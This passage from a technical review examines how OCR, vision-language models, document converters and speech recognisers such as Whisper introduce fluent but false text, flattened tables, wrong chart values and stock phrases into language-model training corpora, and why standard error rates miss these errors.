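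Fluent errors can therefore have different causes in different models. A model needs little information from the page to produce a predictable word, so a low gain alone is not a reason to suspect a token. Correct tokens in Greek also had low median gains, between 0.45 and 1.12.

For a training corpus, it matters more that these errors look like normal text. When a VLM misread letters in a Greek word, it produced a real word 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. For Arabic, the figures were 45%, 22% and 34%.

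### Old spellings and later facts

Older books are another test of a model's learned language patterns, because the language has changed since they were printed. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* compared a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with TrOCR, a smaller model built for OCR. The researchers trained both on about 195,000 line images of old print or imitations of it, with transcriptions that kept the original spelling, and tested them on about 10,000 lines from other books.

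Qwen was clearly more accurate, with a CER of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05%. Its advantage was larger on black-and-white scans, where the rates were 0.77% and 1.46%. The errors that Qwen did make included these:

| Printed text | Qwen's transcription |
|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |
| the revolting barons | the revolted barons |
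| imploy their thoughts | employ their thoughts |
| Antient history | Ancient history |

"Merely enforced" nearly reverses the meaning but doesn't look wrong. TrOCR's typical errors are easier to notice. Once the model lost its position in a line, errors could spread along it, as when "lords of, see Lords" became "jects of, see hards". Qwen's errors usually stayed within a few words. The researchers base this contrast largely on examples, and the two models did not differ clearly in their overall share of real-word errors. Like Qwen, TrOCR generates text token by token and can produce a wrong but valid word.

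Modernised spelling is a milder error than a changed meaning, but more systematic. If "antient" becomes "ancient" in book after book, a language model learns a false history of the word's spelling. In the study's examples, Qwen copied the long s after training on faithful transcriptions, so training can remove at least some of this behaviour.

A large gap between a model's diplomatic and reading scores on FineBooks shows that the model changes letter forms such as the long s. But neither score distinguishes writing "employ" where the page has "imploy" from an ordinary misreading, because both count it as one wrong letter.

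A VLM trained on recent text can also add facts that a page's author could not have known. Talkie is a language model trained on text from before 1931, and its developers reported that VLM-based OCR had introduced modern facts into its corpus. This is particularly harmful for such a model because researchers want to test whether it can predict later events without knowing about them, and a leaked fact would look like a successful prediction. Filtering documents by publication date does not help, because the book is from before 1931 and only the transcription contains the later fact.

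The usual error rates are not designed to detect fluent text that is not on the page. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, argues that they miss biases towards the wrong period. If a model transcribed a damaged reference to "the European War" in a 1915 newspaper as "the First World War", the error rate would measure the changed letters but not show that the second name became common only much later.

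### What an average error rate hides

An added name raises the usual error scores very little. If a VLM adds one invented twelve-letter name to a 2,000-character page listing twenty detainees, the name and its line break add 13 characters, or 0.65 percentage points of CER. In the Uruguayan study, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, equivalent to about 34 character edits on such a page. The invented name would account for less than half that many edits, and a page full of wrong accents could score worse than a page with an invented detainee.

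The same Qwen model had a mean CER of 11.17%, more than six times its median, because it failed badly on a small number of pages. DocTR, one of the traditional systems, had a much higher median of 5.74% but a lower mean of 10.23%, so a builder's choice between the two would depend on which figure they used. Pages with missing text or endless repetition raise the mean, but a builder can't tell from either figure that a model swapped one country for another.

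The Uruguayan researchers propose marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference transcript and scoring them separately. This seems the right remedy for invented facts, although it requires someone to mark up each reference transcript.

### Attempts to suppress guessing

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues tried this with two Qwen models. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the extra word errors on pages with scrambled words fell from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but the word error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. On a collection of mostly ordinary text, the instruction could therefore introduce more errors than it prevents. Qwen3.5-4B improved less on the scrambled pages, but its accuracy on unaltered pages fell less.

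*Reading or Guessing?* tested changes to how models select tokens. One method, M3ID, lowers the score of tokens that would also be likely without the image. It reduced the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. Another method, VCD, compares against a deliberately noisy copy of the image instead. It helped both models in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. Blocking every token outside the Greek script raised the median CER of all five VLMs by at least 12 points. Builders with text in many languages would have to test such settings separately for each language, and probably for each model.

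### When guessing is acceptable

Suppressing all guesses would also discard useful ones, such as the "Storage-Rooms" that dots.ocr recovered from a worn advertisement in the Boston newspapers. This is an easy case because the page supports the VLM's guess. The advertisement's heading reads "STORAGE" in large letters, and the rest of the sentence is a stock phrase about applying at a newspaper office. Cargnelutti and colleagues call the result a helpful hallucination.

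People who build training data have good reason to accept such guesses. "Storage-Rooms" is very probably what the printer set, and it is more useful for training a language model than Tesseract's "Ste age Revs". Even a wrong guess at a common word usually does little damage when the goal is for the model to learn general English.

When a surname, price or date is missing, a vision-language model can usually only supply what was common in its own training text. This adds an earlier model's guess to the new corpus, but no information about the past. A gap or an obviously garbled word would be better. The same is true of spelling if the corpus is meant to show how people wrote.

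The standard for good OCR therefore depends on how the text will be used. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) says that OCR output made for training language models is frequently of little use in the humanities. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* concludes that VLMs' lower error rates may outweigh their risks even for demanding editorial work, if editors know which errors to look for. Training corpora are too large for an editor to read, so it is hard to check them this way. Cargnelutti and colleagues published Tesseract's output alongside the VLM's for every crop, so users can at least find places where one version has a fluent sentence and the other has garbled text.

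## Converting tables, formulas, charts and photographs

Much of the meaning of tables, formulas and charts comes from their layout, but a language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens. A converter can drop such content, flatten it into a string of words and numbers, encode it as markup, or describe it in sentences.

*Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) shows how several converters handled a slide containing a diagram of a company's web services. Adobe's extractor left only a marker for a figure. EasyOCR, a traditional engine, output the labels as a list, which keeps most of the words but loses the connections between them. Mistral OCR 3 described Design, Service, Optimization and Marketing as four linked services, while another converter listed Design, Optimization and Marketing as parts of Service. A reader who has only the text can't tell which version matches the slide.

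Dropping a figure from the text makes sense if the builder keeps the image. The standard prompt in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), for example, has the model replace each chart or picture with a tag giving its position on the page. In a text-only corpus, the image that the tag refers to is missing, along with any words inside it.

Markup preserves the most information. Converters usually write tables in HTML or Markdown and formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But Markdown has no merged cells, so the converter has to repeat or move a heading that spans three columns. Some converters turn charts into SVG, a format for drawing shapes. SVG records the height of each bar on the page, so a reader still has to work out its value from the axis.

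### How a flattened table goes wrong

Suppose a parish report contains this table, in which nobody recorded Barton's births:

| Parish | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 14 | 9 |
| Barton | | 21 |
| Corley | 6 | 11 |

Suppose a table lists births and deaths in three parishes, and the cell for Barton's births is empty. A converter that reads down the columns outputs "Parish Ashby Barton Corley Births 14 6 Deaths 9 21 11". Matching the names to the numbers in order gives Barton 6 births, which is Corley's figure. A converter that reads across the rows outputs "Parish Births Deaths Ashby 14 9 Barton 21 Corley 6 11", which makes Barton's 21 deaths look like births. Both versions reproduce every word and number correctly, but neither shows where the empty cell was. HTML avoids this error by giving the empty cell its own pair of tags.

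Markup can still be wrong if the converter misplaces the tags. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 rules for checking the tables used to train its converter. The rules cover blank cells that disappear or get filled, headings over the wrong columns, totals attached to a neighbouring table, and long tables that stop early. Tables can also set off repetition loops, perhaps because their cells often repeat. *MORE* (2026) shows dots.ocr repeating the Russian for "quarter 1926–27" dozens of times while converting a table heading.

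### Small slips, large changes

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models and gives examples of their errors. One model changed the total on a shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370 but kept the amount correct where it was written out in words. Another turned revenue growth of +11% into 112%. A third left the $3,845 total out of a medical bill and widened the cell beside it to fill the gap, so the table still looked complete. A fourth turned a subscript *t* in an actuarial formula into division by *t*.

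If a converter flattens the superscript in "3 × 10⁸ metres per second", the speed of light becomes "3 × 108", or 324 metres per second. In a chart, one mistake about the axis can corrupt every value. Suppose the vertical axis runs from 50 to 100, and two bars reach a tenth and half of the way up, so their values are 55 and 75. A converter that assumes the axis starts at zero outputs 10 and 50, which turns a 36% rise into a fivefold increase.

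### Why standard scores miss these errors

The usual score for tables, TEDS, treats the HTML of a table as a tree and counts the edits needed to turn the converter's tree into the reference:

TEDS = 1 − *d* / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

Here *d* is the edit distance. A wrong tag adds 1 to it, and a wrong cell adds the share of its characters that need changing. A table with ten rows and four columns has about 50 nodes. If "−2.8" loses its minus sign, one of the cell's four characters is missing, so *d* is 0.25 and the table still scores 0.995. If the converter instead tags the four column headings as ordinary cells, the score can fall to 0.92, although no information has changed.

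Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, asked three people to rate 518 converted tables on whether the content had survived. TEDS scores correlated with their ratings at 0.68. Scores from Gemma 4, an open language model prompted to list the errors and then give a mark out of ten, correlated at 0.93. The raters had seen hints about possible errors from a different language model, which may have slightly raised the correlations for language models.

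The standard score for formulas is CDM, which renders the extracted formula and the reference formula as images and counts matching characters. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (Horn and Keuper, 2025) found that CDM's correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, compared with 0.78 for scores from the best language models. The study left out formulas that both kinds of score had rated perfect, which probably lowered the correlations. But it also found that CDM sometimes gives a perfect score to a formula with a misplaced superscript or subscript, an error that changes the formula's meaning.

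Ai2's test set, olmOCR-Bench, has 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on about 1,400 pages. A formula passes if it renders the same way as the reference, and the table tests check which cells are next to each other. *olmOCR 2* explains that the same table can be encoded correctly in several ways, and that counting edits often gives these encodings different scores. The table tests do not cover merged cells or heading levels, and the benchmark has no charts.

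### Results for tables and formulas

*Multimodal OCR* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces dots.mocr, the VLM that later converted the Boston newspapers. On olmOCR-Bench, it passed 90.7% of the tests on tables, 85.9% on formulas in scientific papers and 85.5% on formulas in old scans. Its predecessor, dots.ocr, had passed only 64.2% of the tests on formulas in old scans.

Scores are even higher on OmniDocBench, which has 1,651 pages in its latest version. Its overall score averages text accuracy, TEDS and CDM. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists several small models at about 97 out of 100, including TeleOCR at 96.87. But TeleOCR scored lower in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, which used 1,475 newly generated pages and much the same scoring method. It scored 87.2 on clean images of the pages and 69.1 on versions that people had photographed or shared as compressed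 screenshots. The new pages may be harder, but models are also less likely to have seen them in training.

A model that recognizes text well can still be weaker at converting tables and formulas. Averaged over all versions of those pages, dots.mocr scored 78.0 for text, level with the best model, but 71.5 for tables and 61.6 for formulas. The best scores for tables and formulas were 87.3 and 77.8, both from general-purpose vision-language models.

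Rangapur and colleagues compared recent converters on several tests. All scores in this table are out of 100:

| Converter | olmOCR-Bench, tables and formulas | PulseBench-Tab, cropped tables | ParseBench, tables | ParseBench, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRia-1 | 90.5 | 84 | 92 | 85 |
| LightOnOCR-3 | 90.1 | 82 | 83 | 66 |
| dots.mocr | 87.4 | 82 | 85 | 0 |
| olmOCR 2 | 83.1 | 80 | 73 | 14 |
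| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 80.3 | 75 | 74 | 40 |

Average scores do not show how few tables are converted without errors. OCRia-1 had the highest average on PulseBench-Tab, which has 1,820 tables in nine languages, but it reproduced only 485 of them (27%) perfectly.

Tests on cropped tables don't measure how often a converter leaves a table out of a full page. Horn and Keuper's 2026 test put 451 tables from scientific papers onto 100 generated pages. Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.55 out of 10 and olmOCR 2 scored 4.05, even though olmOCR 2 is close to the best converters on cropped tables. It often left out entire tables, but those it included were nearly perfect. For a training corpus, this is arguably better than including every table with a few wrong numbers in each.

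The weakest converters matter because large corpora already contain their output. GROBID, an older program for converting scientific papers, came last of 21 converters in both of Horn and Keuper's tests, scoring 2.10 for tables and 5.70 for formulas. The best models scored above 9.7 on the formula test, which had 2,052 formulas on 100 pages. Horn and Keuper point out that S2ORC, which supplies scientific text for pretraining corpora such as Dolma, has 8.1 million papers that GROBID converted from PDF and only 1.5 million with LaTeX source.

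Many scientific papers in Hugging Face's PDF dataset may also lack usable formulas. The dataset's pipeline sent files with usable embedded text to Docling. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) lists a version of Docling with an edit distance of 0.999 on English formulas, where 1 means that nothing matches. Hugging Face may have used a different version or different settings.

### Results for charts

Scores vary most for charts, mainly because many converters do not try to extract the data. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,864 values on 568 pages with charts from business and government documents. A value counted as correct if it appeared in a table with the right labels. If the chart did not print the value, the default tolerance was 1%. Gemini 3 Flash got 64.8%. Google's and Microsoft's document services got less than 2%, and Zhang and colleagues explain that most parsers skip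 charts or output their labels as loose text. dots.mocr probably scored zero in the table above for a similar reason, since it converts charts to SVG only in a separate pass.

LlamaParse scored highest in that test, at 78.1%, but it is a product of the company that built the benchmark. OCRia-1 comes from the same company, and the two reports share several authors. OCRia-1's 85% on charts may well be real progress, but an independent test would be better evidence.

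Charts are much easier to convert when their values are printed on them. In *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, He, Peng and colleagues (2026) drew 50 charts twice, once with printed values and once without. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without. They then tested models on 3,600 charts without printed values, containing 33,757 numbers, and gave each model a table with the headings already filled in. The best existing model, GLM-4.5V, had an average error of 5.9%, compared with 4.9% for a smaller model they trained for the task.

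These percentages are relative to the largest value in each chart. If the tallest bar is 200, an error of 5.9% is about 12 units, more than half the value of a bar worth 20. Newer models may do better, but the errors will probably remain hard to notice, because a bad conversion is typically a tidy, correctly labelled table with false or missing numbers. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) found that four VLMs got 19% to 40% of data points wrong and missed another 22% to 42%, while at most 1.4% had wrong labels.

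Diagrams without numbers are also difficult to convert. In *ChartArena* (2026), dots.mocr scored between 19.6 and 28.7 on flowcharts and mind maps, whose meaning depends on their arrows.

For a text-only corpus, dropping a chart without printed values is probably better than converting it. Conversion produces estimates that look as exact as printed figures, and a language model cannot distinguish the two.

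### Machine-written descriptions of pictures

Photographs have no text to recover, so a converter can only drop or describe them. Descriptions enter training data by two routes, and most of the evidence on invented details concerns only one.

Builders of image-text corpora, which are used to train VLMs and image generators, have models write captions for large numbers of pictures. Researchers often check such captions with CHAIR. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), for example, applied it to detailed descriptions of 500 everyday photographs. CHAIR measures two rates, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture and the share of captions that mention at least one such object. These can differ greatly. If 100 captions mention ten objects each, and 50 of those captions include one invented object,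 then 5% of the mentioned objects are invented but half of the captions contain an error.

CHAIR counts only objects, but captions also contain other kinds of invented detail. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) found that invented content was a minor part of each caption and mostly concerned colour, position, quantity or specific features. In one example, a model added that some envelopes were probably for mailing, presumably because "envelopes" and "mailing" often occur together in its training text. To catch such details, *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) had GPT-4o split captions into separate details, then counted the captions with no invented details and classed those with up to two as "low-hallucination".

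Image descriptions enter text-only corpora as a by-product of document conversion. Mistral OCR 3 put its description of the slide directly under the heading "Introduction", as if the company had written it, and added a link to an image at a placeholder web address. OCRia-1 also writes a sentence for each photograph, but puts it inside a marker that labels it as a photograph, so a corpus builder can find and remove it.

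The caption studies are a poor guide to how often such descriptions are wrong, because they used everyday photographs rather than the maps, engravings and diagrams found in documents. An invented detail may also do more harm in a text-only corpus, which lacks the picture that would provide some evidence against the detail when training a VLM.

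## Transcribing speech

Turning a recording into text takes several steps. Software finds the parts that contain speech, cuts them into short pieces, identifies the language, generates the words and joins the pieces together. It may also add punctuation and label the speakers. OpenAI's Whisper does most of this with a single model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

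### From recording to transcript

A voice activity detector is a small program that marks where someone is speaking. If it misses a quiet speaker, those words never reach the recogniser. If it mistakes music for a voice, the recogniser has to transcribe audio that contains no words.

Whisper can also run without a separate detector. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training it to output a no-speech marker for audio without a voice. The marker was not reliable enough on its own, so the software treats a piece of audio as silent only if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the model's confidence in the words it generated is below a second threshold. A stock phrase generated with high confidence therefore stays in the transcript. Zolkepli adds that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, offers neither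 threshold.

Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so the software cuts longer recordings into windows. A cut at exactly 30 seconds could split a word, so Whisper also predicts when each phrase starts and ends, and the next window begins where the last complete phrase ended. If a predicted time is too late, the software skips speech, and if it is too early, the same words appear twice. Radford and colleagues report that Whisper can still omit words at the start or end of a segment. Whisper also predicts the language being spoken, and a mistake can produce a transcript in the wrong language.

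An encoder converts the sound into numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers and the text so far to produce the transcript one token at a time. A VLM transcribes a page similarly, and both kinds of model are prone to repetition loops. Whisper's software detects loops by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses well. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, or the model's confidence is low, the software tries again, choosing tokens more randomly.

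The software can also give the model the previous window's text as context, which helps with unclear words but can carry an error forward. In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven collections of long recordings, adding the context lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 10.2% to 10.0%. On clips from a comedy talk show with many unusual words, it raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2%.

Whisper adds punctuation as it generates the text. A punctuation mistake can reverse a sentence's meaning, since "No, refunds are available" and "No refunds are available" differ only by a comma. Evaluators usually strip punctuation before they calculate word error rate (WER), so the score does not reflect such mistakes. Whisper also does not label speakers, so that requires another program.

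### Why Whisper produces stock phrases

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, paired with transcripts found online. Radford and colleagues kept the transcripts' raw text so that the model would learn to produce natural punctuation and formatting. They tried to remove transcripts made by other speech recognisers, using signs such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also removed most pairs in which the audio and the transcript were in different languages. After training a first model, they manually checked sources on which it had high error rates and found many partial or badly aligned transcripts, as well as machine-made captions that the filters had missed.

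Many captions include the speaker's name, and early versions of Whisper learned to guess these names. The guesses were almost always wrong, because 30 seconds of audio is rarely enough to identify the speaker. The developers fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

Whisper probably also learned credits and sign-offs from captions. A video often ends with music or silence while its captions thank viewers or credit the person who wrote them. YouTube once let viewers write and translate captions for other people's videos and choose to be credited, as Internet Archive's *YouTube Community Contributions* (2020) describes. A model trained on enough of these endings learns to associate silence with credits. This explanation is an inference because OpenAI has not published Whisper's training data, but Whisper's output supports it.

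In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 sound files without speech, such as traffic, animals and static. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit to a group that subtitles videos, appeared more than 500 times.

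The length of the audio had a large effect. In a smaller test on 200 sounds, Whisper produced words for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. The same sound often gave different text when the researchers cut it to a different length, so the phrases do not seem to be mishearings of particular noises. The output then depends on what captions in the training text usually contain at such moments, just as a VLM's reading of a word hidden by a stain depends on its training text.

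Whisper has internal information about whether anyone is speaking. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate speech from other sounds using the decoder's activations, even though Whisper generated confident text for both. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the encoder's activations while Whisper large-v3 was running. This cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

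Loops and stock phrases can also occur together. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast in Amharic, which Whisper transcribes very poorly. From about the tenth minute to the thirtieth, the first large version of Whisper produced more than 40 English requests to subscribe to a channel and almost nothing else. Large-v3 produced similar text for the last several minutes. A corpus builder who reads only the first page of such a transcript would miss the problem.

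### Invented text in recordings of speech

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The recordings came from an archive of speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for segments where two runs gave clearly different text and Whisper's version was longer than the reference transcript, then checked them by hand.

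The researchers found invented text in Whisper's transcripts of 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a recipe involving a large mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a false web address. Invented text was more common in segments with a larger share of silence or background noise.

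The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that appeared in both runs, as a stock phrase might. After OpenAI improved the service, the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023 and found invented text in only 12.

Later measurements show that other speech recognisers share Whisper's problem, which Koenecke and colleagues had concluded was specific to OpenAI. They had taken 187 segments on which Whisper failed, run them through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable errors. Because they chose the segments for Whisper's failures, their test could not find segments where only a competitor would fail.

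The best evidence on real speech comes from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*. They ran seven recognisers, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet, on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. Annotators listened to 3,611 of the segments on which the recognisers disagreed most and marked any output that did not match the audio. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of the transcripts of these segments had such errors.

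Those rates describe unusually difficult audio. Even if no other segments contained invented text, the errors that the annotators found would affect 1.3% to 2.6% of all 57,390 segments, depending on the recogniser. That minimum is close to the 2023 figure for Whisper, although the recordings and methods differ.

On average, ten phrases made up 55% of each recogniser's invented text. "Okay" and "thank you" were among the ten for every recogniser, and such short additions do little harm to a training corpus. But when the researchers used the language model GPT-4o mini to rate severity, it classified more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe distortions of meaning. Some appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, so removing transcripts with high error rates would not remove them all.

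Results for newer recognisers on audio without speech also vary widely. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which despite its name is about whispered speech, tested several on noise alone. The table compares its results with those for Whisper large-v3:

| Recogniser | Audio without speech | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, tested by Barański and colleagues in 2025 | 301,317 sound files | 40.3% |
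| Whisper large-v3, tested by Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |
| Whisper large-v3, tested by Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |
| FunASR, tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* | noise | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR, tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* | noise | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR, tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* | noise | 25.2% |

The three studies used different sounds, so the table can't be used to rank the recognisers. Different settings probably explain most of the gap between the two figures for Whisper on ordinary sounds. The 2025 study ran OpenAI's own software, which can discard windows that seem silent, and fixed the language to English. Zolkepli let the model choose the language and counted what it generated. Anyone who runs Whisper through different software could therefore get much more invented text than a published rate suggests.

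Audio quality also affects how often models invent text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two language models that accept sound. The models rarely invented text on parliamentary speeches, but did so at rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone conversations.

### Removing silence, and its side effects

The simplest defence is to remove the parts of a recording without speech before transcribing it. In 2025, Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added up to 30 seconds of other sounds before or after the speech. The average word error rate rose to 105%, mostly because Whisper invented text. Removing the non-speech parts with SileroVAD, a voice activity detector, reduced the rate to 8.0%. WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it only to 68%.

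Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the finished transcripts, without a detector, gave a word error rate of 17.1%. Combining the deletions with a detector gave 6.5%. But the list of phrases could not include "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often say it.

Many speech datasets contain only clips already trimmed to the speech, so they understate how often recognisers make errors. Zolkepli searched transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words where the voice detector SileroVAD found no voice. These errors appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube sounds, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which keeps only the spoken parts of podcasts and YouTube videos. The rate for whole videos, which corpus builders transcribe, is probably somewhere in between.

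Zolkepli also argues that newer recognisers can inherit Whisper's fault. Developers often train a smaller model on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the invented text. The new model is then trained on good transcripts of speech but hardly any silent clips with an empty transcript, so it never learns when to output nothing. This is plausible, but training on another model's output does not always make the fault worse. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, which learned from Whisper's transcripts, invents less text on long recordings than Whisper does.

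Adding silent clips to the training data can cause the opposite error, in which the model omits real speech. A version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay learned to output less text in general. It produced words for only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, but it correctly transcribed just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, and output nothing for 58% of clips with repeated words.

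Zolkepli trained the model on both silent clips and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that it had to tell them apart. The best version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and correctly transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases. However, its WER on clear English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

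### Names, numbers and code

Names are often the most informative words in a recording and among the hardest to transcribe. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, compares YouTube's automatic transcript of the closing credits of *On the Media*, an American radio show, with the names on the show's website:

| Name | Automatic transcript |
|---|---|
| Candice Wang | Candace Wong |
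| Micah Loewinger | Michael Owinger |
| Eloise Blondiau | Eloise Blondio |
| Rebecca Clark-Callendar | Rebecca Clark |
| Jennifer Munson | Jennifer Mnson |
| Brooke Gladstone | Broo Gladstone |

The automatic transcript got names wrong even though the correct ones were on the show's website. "Mnson" is easy to recognise as an error, but "Candace Wong" could be a different person. No speech recogniser can tell from the sound alone whether someone spells her name Candice or Candace. It would need other information, such as the video's description.

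These errors, like an invented name on a scanned page, hardly change the usual score. Eight wrong words in an hour of speech add less than 0.1 percentage points to the WER. If the credits are similar every week, a model could also be trained on the same wrong name many times.

A speech recogniser can write a number incorrectly even when it identifies every word correctly. "A hundred and five thousand" can mean 105,000 or two separate numbers, 100 and 5,000. Evaluators often standardise numbers before calculating the error rate, so the rate may not show which form a number takes in the transcript. Radford and colleagues' scoring software, for instance, treats "sixty-eight million dollars" and "$68 million" as the same.

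Formulas and code lose more in transcription because speech leaves out much of their structure. A lecturer who says "one over x plus two" could mean 1/x + 2 or 1/(x + 2), and students can tell which from the board. In a programming video, the speaker may say "now we change this line" while the code appears only on the screen, so even a perfect transcript would contain no code. Transcripts of such videos can still teach a model how people explain programming, but they are a poor source of programs.

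### Hesitations and speakers

People repeat themselves, say "um" and abandon sentences halfway. Someone might say "I went, no, she went on Tuesday", which a caption writer would shorten to "She went on Tuesday". The caption is easier to read, but it removes evidence of how people talk. OpenAI trained Whisper on captions in many styles, so the model does not follow a single rule for keeping or removing these features. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' examples, Whisper's transcript contains a string of "um"s that the reference transcript does not have.

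A transcript's meaning can change when it doesn't show who is speaking. If an interviewer says "You knew about the leak" and the guest replies "I knew nothing about it", a transcript without labels or line breaks reads as if one person contradicted themselves. Language Log notes that YouTube's automatic transcripts do not divide speech into phrases or label the speakers.

Diarization means working out who spoke when. In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) applied it to part of SPoRC, a corpus of 1.1 million English podcast episodes from May and June 2020. They separated the voices with a program called pyannote, then matched each word to a voice by its time in the recording. About 63% of the diarized episodes had at least two speakers, so without speaker labels most of the transcripts would not show who said what.

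Pyannote detected changes of speaker well, but sometimes assigned short stretches to speakers who did not exist. The researchers therefore dropped any speaker with less than 5% of the talking time, which also removed some advertisements. When two people spoke at once, the researchers assigned the words to the person who had started first. Diarization took about 22,000 hours of GPU time for 220,000 hours of audio. Because it took so much computing time, only 370,000 episodes have speaker turns, and the transcripts of the other two-thirds are unbroken text.

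### Captions, translations and new transcripts

A builder who wants text from online videos can use existing captions or transcribe the audio again. Each option has different faults:

| Source | Main advantage | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Captions written by people | The writer can look up names and terms | Shortened speech, descriptions of sounds, credits |
| YouTube's automatic captions | No transcription cost | Wrong names, short fragments, no speaker labels |
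| Machine translations of captions | Text in more languages | The original errors plus translation errors |
| New transcription | The builder chooses the recogniser and settings | Computing cost, invented text, the same errors throughout |

It is often unclear whether a dataset's transcripts were written by people or produced by a speech recogniser. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) collected YouTube audio with both uploaded and automatic captions. It calls the uploaded captions "manual" only because users supplied them, and those users may have made them with a recogniser. Some of the uploaded captions describe laughter or music instead of giving the words.

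Li and colleagues trained one English speech recogniser on 100,000 clips with uploaded captions and another on 100,000 clips with automatic captions. The character error rate was 14.9% for the recogniser trained on uploaded captions and 32.3% for the one trained on automatic captions. Nearly all the difference came from the second recogniser leaving out more text, and the two substituted wrong characters about equally often.

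Automatic captions are probably better for language models than this result suggests. YouTube splits them into fragments of at most 44 characters, many of which do not line up with the audio. Poor timing harms a speech recogniser, which has to match sounds to words, but it hardly matters once the fragments are joined into plain text. Across all languages in YODAS, manual and automatic captions both average about ten characters per second of audio, so the automatic ones do not seem to leave out much more speech than the manual ones.

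heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training* reports that Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce used a dataset of existing YouTube subtitles, so they did not have to transcribe the audio. The builders of the Common Pile instead made new transcripts with Whisper. Their corpus should therefore contain fewer caption credits copied from YouTube, but Whisper can still generate credits itself.

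It is unclear whether any of the YouTube transcripts in Common Corpus are machine-translated. They come from YouTube-Commons, a dataset by the French company Pleias. Oumi, which makes software for training models, says YouTube-Commons contains 22.7 million original and automatically translated transcripts of about 3.2 million videos, or about seven per video. Princeton University's catalogue also lists an original and a translated language for each transcript. But Langlais and colleagues write that the data in Common Corpus was never machine-translated. Both accounts could be true if Common Corpus took only the original-language transcripts, which should be easy to check from the language labels.

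Translating a transcript multiplies its errors. If the English transcript has the wrong name, "Candace Wong", six translations of it will probably repeat the mistake, and a model will be trained on seven documents that agree. Langlais and colleagues built their tools for finding and correcting errors for OCR, and a fluent sentence with the wrong name contains nothing that looks like an OCR error.

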